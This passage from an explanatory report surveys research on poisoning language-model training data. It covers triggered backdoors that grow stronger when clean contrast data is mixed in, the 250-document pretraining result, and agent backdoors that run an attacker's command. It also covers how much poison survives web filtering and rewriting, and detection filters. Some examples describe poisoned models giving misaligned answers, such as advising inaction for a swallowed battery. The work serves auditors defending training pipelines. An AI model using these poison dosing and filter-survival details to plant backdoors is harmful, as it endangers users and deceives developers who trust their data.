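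A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. Adding 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000 reduced the poisoned fraction from 100% to less than 5%, but with this mix the student answered in German on 72.0% of the prompts that contained the trigger name and on none of the others.

The researchers also held the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poison fraction. The rate of German answers was 0% when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. The exact peak is uncertain, because in a second set of runs with newly generated data, the average at 30% poison was only 36.7% and the highest average came at 35%.

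Adding clean data also lengthens the training, but the extra steps alone don't explain the result. Students trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as the largest mixture required, still gave no German answers. Using more poison without clean data had little effect. Students trained for about as long on 100,000 poisoned lists alone answered in German at most 4.0% of the time, and about as often for names that had never appeared in training as for the trigger name. The poison also works without being repeated. A single pass through 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists, which took about the same number of steps, produced German answers at a rate of 84.0%.

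A second model, Gemma-3-4B, went from 0% to 98.7% as clean lists were added to 15,000 poisoned ones. One Qwen student learned five backdoors at once, each linking a name to a different language. When the triggers were common American names, it learned only the German and French backdoors.

### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

Number lists might be a special case, because they transmit a trait only between closely related models. Three more experiments show the same pattern without subliminal learning.

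| Experiment | Poison alone | With clean data | With clean data, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers after number lists | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona after old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers after reward hacking | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

In the bird experiment, the poison was 600 requests to name a bird, each containing the trigger name and answered with a bird name from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that is no longer used. The clean examples were 20,000 similar requests that had other names in place of the trigger and were answered with bird names from the same book that are still used. When given the trigger name, the student answered questions about money or immigration as though it lived in the 19th century. To check that the poison caused this, rather than the longer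 training, Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma on the same total number of examples but poisoned only 100. The rate of 19th-century answers was 7.7%, compared with 77.3% for 600 poisoned examples.

The bird percentages are probably too high, because a lenient model judged the answers. A person reread 220 of the Gemma answers that the judge had counted and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. A stricter second reader accepted just 27.5% of a smaller sample. The rest mostly contained scraps of archaic language, which also appeared only with the trigger, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain.

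The reward-hacking experiment is more worrying, because the trigger was a safety measure. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for an undesired behavior so that the model learns less of it. In Clarke and colleagues' version, each poisoned example was a small task with an instruction that only the grade matters and a sample answer that exploits the grading rule. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, and every run took the same number of steps.

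The student trained on poison alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, only slightly more than the 5.4% for students trained only on clean examples. When 20% of the training data was poison and the rest was clean, the rate was 15.7%, and the answers included advice to wait and do nothing about a child who might have swallowed a button battery. A different instruction that resembled the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, so the behavior was not limited to the prompt's exact wording.

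The last experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch in one corner of 500 digits from 0 to 4 and labeled them all 7. The training data also included correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The trained network misread only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, it fell to 6.2%.

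Without the clean digits, the network also classified 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had learned to associate the false label more with the shapes of those digits than with the patch. When the training data also included clean, correctly labeled digits of the same shapes, those shapes no longer reliably predicted a 7, so the patch became the best predictor.

### Which mixtures work

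Clean data strengthens the poison most when it matches the poison in task and format but lacks the trigger and the trait. In sets of 5,000 bird examples with 4% poison, Qwen showed the persona 60.1% of the time when the clean answers gave the modern names of the same birds, and about 40% of the time when they named other birds. General instruction data had no effect in this setup.

Replacing all the clean number lists with unrelated instruction data had no effect either. When it replaced only half of them, German answers fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers in the instruction data. Unrelated material therefore doesn't protect a dataset that also contains some contrasting clean data. The kind of clean data mattered less in the reward-hacking experiment. General instructions from Alpaca raised the rate slightly, from 6.7% for poison alone to 9.7%, while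 math problems gave 6.0%.

The poison must also have a trigger that the clean data lacks. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate fell to 0% in all nine, including some where it had been above 90%.

The attack also needs a minimum amount of poison. Mixed with 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, 500 produced a rate of 18.0%, and 1,500 produced 70.0%. The minimum seems to depend on the batch size, the number of examples that the model processes before each update of its weights. With 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, batches of 64 or fewer never produced a German answer, while three runs with batches of 256 reached 24%, 2% and 24%. When poison is this scarce, the attack appears to need roughly one poisoned example per batch. Too much clean data can therefore weaken the poison, and 500 poisoned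 lists did work better among 25,000 clean lists than among 200,000.

### Why contrast helps

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as an explanation. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) always occurs together with the trigger (the name), so linking German to either one fits the data. Training favors the link that requires the smaller change to the model. The researchers assume that this is the link to the task, because the network represents the task much more strongly than a name. Ordinary questions don't involve continuing lists, so German never appears in the answers. Clean lists contain the task without German, which rules out linking German to the task.

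A small case with invented numbers illustrates this. Let $a$ be the weight on the task and $b$ the weight on the trigger. A poisoned row contains both and shows the trait fully, so it calls for $a + b = 1$. The fit also pays a penalty for large weights, 1 times $a^2$ and 100 times $b^2$, because the name is the weaker feature. With 100 poisoned rows and no clean ones, the fit minimizes

$$100(1-a-b)^2 + a^2 + 100b^2.$$

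Setting the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ to zero gives

$$100(1-a-b) = a \quad\text{and}\quad 100(1-a-b) = 100b.$$

So $a = 100b$. Substituting this into the second equation gives $1 - 101b = b$, so $b = 1/102 \approx 0.01$ and $a \approx 0.98$, which means that almost all of the trait is attached to the task.

Now add 10,000 clean rows. Each contains the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, so it calls for $a = 0$ and adds $a^2$ to the total:

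$$100(1-a-b)^2 + 10{,}001a^2 + 100b^2.$$

The derivatives now give $100(1-a-b) = 10{,}001a = 100b$, so $a \approx 0.01b$. Then $1 - 1.01b \approx b$, so $b \approx 1/2.01 \approx 0.50$. On a chat question that contains the name but no list, the predicted strength of the trait is $b$, which has risen from 1% to 50% although the poisoned rows are the same. The increase comes from an interaction between the poisoned and clean rows, so scoring each poisoned row by itself would miss it.

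The general formula has $n_p$ poisoned examples, $n_c$ clean ones, penalties $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$, and a number $q$ between 0 and 1 for how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one:

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda_b/n_p + \lambda_b/(\lambda_a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Unrelated data has $q = 0$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. Even unlimited clean data can't raise $b$ above $1/(1+\lambda_b/n_p)$, which in the invented case is 0.50 for 100 poisoned rows but only 0.09 for 10. This limit explains why a minimum amount of poison is needed. With the total size fixed, $b$ peaks at a poison fraction of about $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, which is never more than one half. The observed peak near 30% would imply a $q$ of about 0.18. That seems low for clean lists built from the same templates as the poisoned ones, so the fit to the real experiment is loose.

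Activation measurements in two of the students support the basic idea. Clarke and colleagues found that the instruction to speak German moves the original model's activations 736 units on their scale. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved the activations 100 units in that direction on prompts with the trigger name and 51 on prompts with other names. This slight general drift toward German never showed in the answers. Training on the mixture moved the activations 600 units toward German on prompts with the trigger name and hardly at all on prompts with other names.

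#### Where the explanation fails

According to the formula, no amount of poison should work without clean data, but in Gemma a large amount did. Its average peak rate of German answers was 26% after training on 50,000 poisoned lists alone, 76% after 100,000, and 100% after 200,000. Qwen also learned from poison alone, at rates of 28% to 70%, when the researchers used 30,000 lists and inserted the trigger name only after the teacher had written them. For these students, clean data helped within a certain range of poison counts and was unnecessary or useless outside it.

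The role of the penalty is also unclear. Raising both penalties lowers $b$ in the formula, so restraining the student more tightly should weaken the backdoor. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that such restraints strengthen subliminal learning. Their students had no trigger to learn, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, the regression model can't be a general account of how traits pass through data.

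The evidence for homeopathic learning comes from a narrow range of cases. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), the researchers' summary, describes it as an effect in small models fine-tuned on datasets they constructed. The language models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger models.

The effect also failed to appear with a dataset of risky financial advice. That poison was already strong without clean data, since 1,500 examples alone made the student misaligned on 19% to 25% of ordinary questions. Besides activating a weak poison, clean data can hide the damage from a strong one. When the poisoned examples carried a trigger and 30,000 general instructions were added, the student gave misaligned answers to about half of the questions that included the trigger, and to no more of the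 other questions than an untrained model would.

### Testing data in its final mixture

The team with 50,000 question-and-answer pairs might reasonably decide to test each source separately. Suppose 5,000 of the pairs come from a subcontractor and all mention one product. The team fine-tunes a trial model on those 5,000, asks it questions and finds nothing wrong, just as Clarke and colleagues found nothing after training on 5,000 poisoned lists. It then adds the other 45,000 pairs, which have the same format but never mention the product, and so could supply the contrast that the poison lacked.

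A team therefore needs to test a supplier's data in the mixture it will train on. A good result for one mixture doesn't carry over to another, so adding a clean dataset later is a reason to test again. The attacker doesn't need to control the clean data, though doing so can help. In a further experiment with number lists from a misaligned teacher, the student's highest rate of misaligned answers was 74.6% when that teacher also wrote the clean lists and 33.6% when the original model wrote them.

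The test should also use the training settings planned for the final model. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time when all its weights were trained, and 87% of the time when only the smallest possible LoRA add-on was trained. Nief and colleagues had found that small add-ons transfer little of a teacher's preference. Feng and colleagues attributed that result to using one learning rate for every add-on size. When they tuned the rate separately for each size, the smallest add-on transferred the most. Training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly when the data contained 500,000 different lists.

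The choice of optimizer doesn't reliably prevent this either. Plain gradient descent never produced German answers in Clarke and colleagues' runs, but Feng and colleagues got it to transmit a preference by using 100,000 different lists instead of repeating the same 10,000.

Training on a small sample of the mixture would take less compute, but it can make a poisoned mixture look safe. A one-tenth sample has the same fraction of poison documents but only a tenth as many. Clarke and colleagues found that the same fraction can produce a high rate of German answers when the training set is large and none when it is small. The AI company Anthropic likewise criticizes pretraining studies for assuming that attackers control a percentage of the data.

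Even a full-scale trial can miss a backdoor if the auditor doesn't know the trigger. The auditor can partly work around this because the trigger must be something that the poisoned examples have and similar clean examples lack. They can list the features that distinguish each source, such as a product name, a template or a standing instruction, and include them in the test prompts. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing such features before mixing data from different sources, but haven't tested this. Neither measure would work against a supplier that puts the trigger in only some of its pairs and uses the rest as the contrast.

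## Estimating how many documents an attack needs

As training datasets grow, an attack becomes harder if it needs a fixed share of the data, but easier if it needs a fixed number of documents, because there are more opportunities to insert them. Researchers mostly expressed the amount needed as a share. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor by controlling 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

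A few earlier studies reported counts of poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues (2023) needed as few as 100 to make a language model treat chosen phrases as negative. Bowen and colleagues (2024) found that larger models are usually easier to poison. But testing whether the count or the share matters requires keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grows. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers train larger models on more.

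### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a compute budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

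The backdoor was simple: after the trigger, the model should produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first. Their measure was perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big),$$

which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token $t_i$ in a text of $T$ tokens. They compared the text that a model generated with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

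The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poison fraction was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

For a 600-million-parameter model trained on the standard 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%, more than 20 times as high, yet the attack worked about equally well on both models. The threshold for this attack must lie between 100 and 250 documents.

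In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. They used an open model with 6.9 billion parameters that was halfway through pretraining, and varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even when some had been trained on far more clean text.

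How the poisoned examples were spread across training batches made some difference. Souly and colleagues tried making 10%, 25% and 50% of each poisoned batch poison, and the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when the share was large. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Spreading ten poisoned examples over ten batches gives it ten such updates, instead of the one it gets if they all share a batch. A real attacker would rarely run into this problem, because a few hundred documents scattered through a web corpus almost never share a batch.

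At the other extreme, Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor seemed to need about one poisoned number list per batch. That can't be a general rule, because even if the 13-billion-parameter model had trained on batches of 4 million tokens, more than 99% of its 65,000 batches would have contained no poison.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the German-switching backdoor fades. Once the success rate was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had arranged the poison, though one backdoor that weakened faster than another at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They had only three such cases and drew no general rule from them.

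#### The same result in fine-tuning

In the fine-tuning experiments, the attacker wanted a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, a range that includes the supplier's 50,000 pairs. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and using a hundred times more clean data had little effect. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

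The contents of the clean data make this result less surprising. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. This pairing is very close to the contrast that Clarke and colleagues found most helpful to a backdoor. The rest of the clean data was ordinary instructions with neither the trigger nor a harmful request. So when the researchers added more clean data, almost none of the new examples were relevant to what the model learned from the poison.

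### Why 250 harmless documents may not be enough

The documents behind the 250 figure were not harmless in content. Each began as ordinary text, then broke off into hundreds of random tokens. The poisoned fine-tuning examples answered harmful requests. A reader would object to any one of these, and a fairly crude filter could remove most of the gibberish. The poison for the German-switching backdoor taught only a change of language, which is neither gibberish nor harmful, but the 250 figure doesn't come from that experiment. We can therefore infer very little from the 250 figure about whether 250 documents that look harmless would be enough.

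There are reasons to expect a higher number. A page of random tokens is very different from normal text, so each document changes the model a lot. A concise answer that slightly favors the United Kingdom changes it much less. The closest case so far is Clarke and colleagues' attack, which used number lists that look harmless and have a trigger. It began to work at 500 poisoned lists and worked well at 1,500. That is two to six times the 250 documents used in the gibberish backdoor, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for the ratio to mean much.

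Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complicated behavior takes more data, and they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

### When the fraction decides

Draganov and colleagues got the opposite result with Phantom Transfer, their attack that uses concise answers. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 on sets of 5,000 or 10,000 prompt-answer pairs, in which some of the answers came from a teacher model told to love Catholicism. Two thousand poisoned pairs in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, which suggests that the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned pairs, 40% in both sets, rather than their number.

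The evidence is thin: one student model, one target, and a twofold difference in size, against the hundredfold range in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. But a fraction is what one would expect for an attack without a trigger. Suppose $a$ is the strength of a trait in ordinary answers. Each of $n_p$ poisoned pairs calls for $a = 1$ and each of $n_c$ clean pairs calls for $a = 0$. With a penalty $\lambda$ for changing the model, as in the regression model for number lists, training minimizes

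$$n_p(1-a)^2 + n_c a^2 + \lambda a^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c + \lambda}.$$

If $\lambda = 100$ (an invented figure), then 2,000 poisoned pairs out of 5,000 give $a = 2{,}000/5{,}100 \approx 0.39$. Doubling both counts gives $4{,}000/10{,}100 \approx 0.40$. When $\lambda$ is small relative to the total number of pairs, $a$ is nearly equal to the poison fraction.

Now let the trait depend on a trigger, with strength $b$. The clean pairs don't contain the trigger, so they put no pressure on $b$, and the $n_c$ term disappears:

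$$n_p(1-b)^2 + \lambda b^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{n_p}{n_p + \lambda}.$$

Here 250 poisoned examples give $250/350 \approx 0.71$, however much clean data there is. This is also the upper limit that the earlier regression model approaches as clean contrast increases. The formula is too smooth to be right in detail, since it gives 0.5 for 100 poisoned examples, which had no effect in the pretraining runs.

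Signal strength could produce a similar difference without any trigger. If one glaring example has as much effect as 1,000 subtle ones, 250 glaring examples count as 250,000 subtle ones. Among 50,000 clean pairs, that gives $a = 250{,}000/300{,}100 \approx 0.83$. An experimenter would have to add a great deal of clean data before noticing that the fraction of poisoned examples mattered, whereas with subtle examples the effect of dilution would be noticeable immediately.

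The stage of training is a weaker explanation. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, while the 72 models were pretrained from scratch, but Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, determined whether an attack succeeded in fine-tuning too. A more direct test would use the version of Phantom Transfer that has a trigger, hold the number of poisoned pairs fixed and keep adding clean ones.

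#### A preference between two brands

Some figures from another pretraining experiment suggest that an attack can depend on the number of poisoned documents even without a deliberate trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short questions and answers that favored one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

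Every model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poison fraction, larger models trained on more poison. Two runs with similar amounts of poison showed about the same effect, although the fraction was ten times lower in one. At a fraction of 0.01%, the smallest model trained on about 260,000 tokens of poison, and its preference for the favored company was 9.5 percentage points above a clean model's. At 0.001%, the model with 709 million parameters trained on about 284,000 tokens of poison, and the difference was 11.1 points.

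The comparison is imperfect because the larger model may learn more from each example. But the result fits the regression model if the company names acted as a trigger. Only a tiny share of web text compares Citroën with Renault, so almost nothing in the corpus contradicted the poison. In Phantom Transfer, by contrast, every clean answer is the same kind of text as the poisoned ones and trains the student to write it without the sentiment. It may therefore be useful for an auditor to estimate how much of the clean data covers the poison's subject, but this is hard to do before knowing the subject.

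### How many documents the agent backdoor needed

Hu and colleagues took up the two questions that Souly and colleagues left open. Their backdoor makes an agent run an attacker's command, which is more complicated than producing gibberish, and they measured it after a full course of clean fine-tuning. They tried an ordinary trigger, a file path that contains a company's name, and a rare one, a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text.

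The headline rate of 92.7% counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries runs the command. If every prompt were equally susceptible, that would imply a success rate of 8% per try. The measured rate per try was much higher, at 50.9%, because many prompts triggered the command most of the time and some almost never did. The table gives both measured rates for models whose pretraining data was 0.1% poison, averaged over three training runs.

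| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, per try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

How steep the growth looks depends on the measure. With the ordinary trigger, the rate over 32 tries rises sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the rate per try rises about seventyfold. Results also vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random seed. At 1.7 billion parameters, the rate per try was 1.5% in one such run and 25.7% in another.

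Clean fine-tuning did almost nothing to remove the backdoor from the largest model. With the ordinary trigger, the rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after training on sample answers, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after the graded command-line tasks. Hu and colleagues expect models much larger than 4 billion parameters to be at least as vulnerable, but they had no budget to pretrain one. They also didn't test the intermediate stage that many developers now add after pretraining, which uses a larger share of high-quality text.

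How the documents were written mattered most. The figures above are for prose that states the attacker's rule as a fact, like a manual or a change log. When Hu and colleagues used the same poison fraction but wrote the poison as sample conversations that show the behavior, the rate for the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. The prose documents were thus much more effective, and they were also less conspicuous. Hu and colleagues think the model learns a habit from the conversations, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, but learns something closer to a belief from the prose. A count from one experiment is therefore of little use for estimating how many documents an attack needs if its documents are written differently.

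#### At lower doses

The paper's summary reports roughly 92% success at a poison fraction of 0.1%, and a rate still above zero at 0.0005%. Those two results come from different triggers. Hu and colleagues lowered the dose in the 4-billion-parameter model only step by step with the rare trigger, in single runs:

| Poison fraction | Poisoned documents | Any of 32 tries | Per try |
|---|---|---|---|
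| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

A rate of 0.07% per try is about 22 successes in 32,000 attempts. The same model never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor is probably real, though very weak. An attacker who can reach thousands of users might still find that rate high enough. An auditor who ran a few hundred test prompts once each would probably miss the backdoor.

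Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, covering all three model sizes and both triggers, and the agent backdoor had a 0.0% success rate in every run. Document length explains part of the difference from the earlier gibberish experiment. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the poison in that experiment. A fairer comparison uses 2,500 of their documents, or about 500,000 tokens. That much gibberish reliably broke models with up to 13 billion parameters, while with a similar amount of technical prose, the agent backdoor succeeded in 0.07% of tries.

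These runs can't show whether the agent backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or their fraction of the corpus. With 50,000 poisoned documents in a 40-billion-token corpus, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had a rate of 20.8% over 32 tries. With the same number in a 100-billion-token corpus, the larger model had a rate of 0.8%. Chance is at least as likely as dilution to explain the difference, because the smaller model reached only 9.4% in the best of three runs with about ten times as many poisoned documents in the larger corpus.

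### Which documents survive collection

All these counts refer to documents that reach the training data. If a developer's processing removes a share $r$ of the poison, an attacker who needs $n$ documents has to start with $n/(1-r)$. A filter that catches 90% of the poison raises the requirement from 250 documents to 2,500, which makes the attack harder but perhaps still feasible.

Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison survives the processing behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. They worked with stored copies of web pages, so they altered no real site. They placed short poisoned passages in the copies and put the pages through the dataset's own tools. The step that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the passages. After that, 28.8% of the pages passed a set of simple rules about length, symbols and repetition, 40.4% of the remainder passed the filters for English,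 and 47.1% of what was left passed a quality classifier. Altogether,

$$0.719 \times 0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471 \approx 3.9\%$$

of the poisoned passages would have reached the training data. To end up with 250, an attacker would need about 6,300 on pages that the crawler had already collected.

Most of this loss is unrelated to the poison. When Graf and colleagues left the original text in place, 7.2% of pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of the poisoned pages. The filters score whole pages, and a short passage hardly changes the score. The researchers also had a language model revise its poisoned passages over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the pass rate didn't improve significantly. Other developers' processing may be stricter or more lenient.

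#### After automatic rewriting

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison, with 257 to 310 documents of each kind that had already passed the filters. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Fluent claims, such as the statement that one company is better than another, survived in 65.3% of documents. Random characters meant to produce gibberish survived in 1.2%, and poison that repeats a question word for word survived in 1.0%. For a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, the answers survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger, a meaningless string, survived in only 6.7%.

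So rewriting would have destroyed nearly all of the documents behind the 250-document result, along with most backdoors that rely on an odd string. It leaves the poison that a human reader would also accept. A trigger made of ordinary words should survive rewriting more often than a meaningless string, since a model rewriting a paragraph about a company would probably keep the company's name. Graf and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

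A claim that survives won't necessarily still affect the model. The models in the training experiment learned from the original wording, and fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poison, the preference for the attacker's company was 19.0 points above the clean model's after pretraining and 2.6 points above it after fine-tuning. The smallest model kept more of the effect, 7.4 of its 18.6 points. Each figure comes from 60 test comparisons, so a 2.6-point difference amounts to fewer than two answers.

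Fine-tuning thus removed this poison more completely from larger models, whereas the agent backdoor persisted better in larger models. The variety of the poisoned documents may be part of the reason, since Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts for each pair of companies, while Hu and colleagues' documents covered 10,000 topics in 50 styles. The attacks also had different aims, and fine-tuning on ordinary conversations gives a model plenty of practice at balanced answers but probably very little at handling file paths that contain a particular name. Whatever the reason, the trend with model size for one kind of poison doesn't predict the trend for another.

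### Poison in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data usually doesn't pass through these web filters, and it comes from fewer contributors. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) finds that a small number of poisoned examples is also enough to attack models that act as agents. It considers three attack routes: poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, a base model that already contains a backdoor, and a poisoned environment. Developers often create training data for agents by recording a model as it works on tasks. An attacker who controls something the model encounters during those tasks can influence the recording without access to the dataset.

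Companies have begun to treat this as a practical security problem. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The researchers work in Microsoft's security research group and its AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses.

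The recorded runs are the difficult part for a customer, because a supplier can be honest, check its staff, write none of the examples itself and still deliver poisoned data. Counting the people with access to the files also wouldn't help much in estimating how many examples an attacker could have influenced.

### Estimates for the 50,000 pairs

The number of poisoned pairs that the team should worry about depends on what the attacker wants. The table applies three of the results to a set of 50,000 pairs.

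| Poison | Trigger | Basis | Poisoned pairs in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish or harmful answers | yes | Souly and colleagues: 250 documents | about 250 (0.5%) |
| Number lists that look harmless | yes | Clarke and colleagues: 500 to 1,500 lists | 500 to 1,500 (1% to 3%) |
| Concise answers that look harmless | no | Draganov and colleagues: 40% of the set | 20,000 (40%) |

The first row is only a rough minimum for conspicuous poison. It comes from pretraining with long documents, and the attack in the 2023 study worked with 100 short examples on an older model. For pairs that a reader would accept, the low estimate is about 500 and the high estimate is 20,000. Both could be off by a large factor. The low estimate is based on small models, a teacher and student that started from the same weights, and a batch size that suited the attack. The high estimate is based on a mixture that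 worked, but there is no evidence that 40% is the smallest share that would work.

Some results don't fit either estimate well. Fifty answers in the style of a workplace consultant were enough to shift GPT-4.1 to the left, but they were the entire training set, so the count was small and the fraction was 100%. Logit-linear selection has no poisoned pairs to count, because the attacker only chooses which pairs to leave out.

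The 40-fold gap between 500 and 20,000 matters most for deciding whom to suspect. A contractor who wrote 1,000 of the pairs could plausibly plant a backdoor, but probably not a general fondness for a country or a politician. The supplier could do either, because it controls all 50,000 pairs and could poison every answer, as Draganov and colleagues did in their main experiments. Limiting how much any one contributor can write would help against contractors but not against the supplier.

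Even the low estimate is large enough for a random sample to include some of the poisoned pairs. If 500 of the pairs are poisoned, a random sample of 500 would contain five of them on average, and would contain none less than 1% of the time. The person reading the sample would still have to tell the poisoned pairs from the rest.

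## Checking documents one at a time

The team can't read 50,000 pairs, but a program can score every pair and delete the most suspicious ones. Filters like this stop poison that looks strange, but they do little against Phantom Transfer, the attack that hides a sentiment in concise answers. This is true even when the people running the filters know exactly which sentiment to look for.

### What the filters measure

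The simplest filter looks for words that are unusually common in the suspect dataset. Draganov and colleagues divided each word's frequency in that dataset by its frequency in a reference dataset, then deleted every example containing a word whose ratio was too high. They set the cutoff so that the filter would delete at most 5% of a clean dataset. This works well against a made-up trigger word, which has a very high ratio because it appears almost only in the poisoned examples.

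A language model can also judge the examples. In the basic version, the judge read up to 1,000 of them, described any suspicious themes, and then checked every example against that description. In the "oracle" version, the researchers instead gave the judge a full account of the attack, including the target. A real defender would not have this information. They also built an oracle version of the word filter, which used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, so the poison was the only difference between the two datasets.

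Training a classifier to detect poison requires labeled samples of it. Draganov and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to distinguish five kinds of examples (clean, and poisoned for each of their four targets), using 12,000 of each kind. It classified 40% of new examples correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

Outlier methods need no samples of poison. They represent each document as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for embeddings that lie apart from the rest. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method in which the defender trains a network on the untrusted data and splits its internal activations for each label into two clusters. This produces two clusters even when the data is clean, so the defender needs a further test, such as comparing their sizes. Clean data tends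 to split about evenly, so a cluster much smaller than the other is suspicious. Another method, the isolation forest, repeatedly divides the data at random and flags the documents that end up alone after the fewest divisions.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the direction $v$ along which the embeddings vary most. If $h_i$ is a document's embedding and $\bar h$ is the average, the document's score is

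$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned examples there could be, deletes 1.5 times that many from the top of the ranking, and retrains. Tran and colleagues proved that this kind of ranking separates poison from clean data if the two groups' averages are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

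where $\varepsilon$ is the poison fraction and $\sigma$ is the most that either group varies in any direction, as a standard deviation. At a poison fraction of 1%, the averages have to be about 24 standard deviations apart. The method can work with a smaller gap than the proof requires, but it was designed for conspicuous groups.

It also fails when the poison differs from the clean data along a direction in which the data as a whole varies little, because $v$ then points elsewhere. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrected for this by estimating the average and spread of the clean data with methods that a minority of poisoned examples can't distort much. It then rescaled the embeddings so that clean data would vary equally in every direction, which made the previously hidden poison stand out.

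Several of these methods draw their evidence from the whole dataset but still deliver their verdict on single documents:

| Method | Evidence | What it removes |
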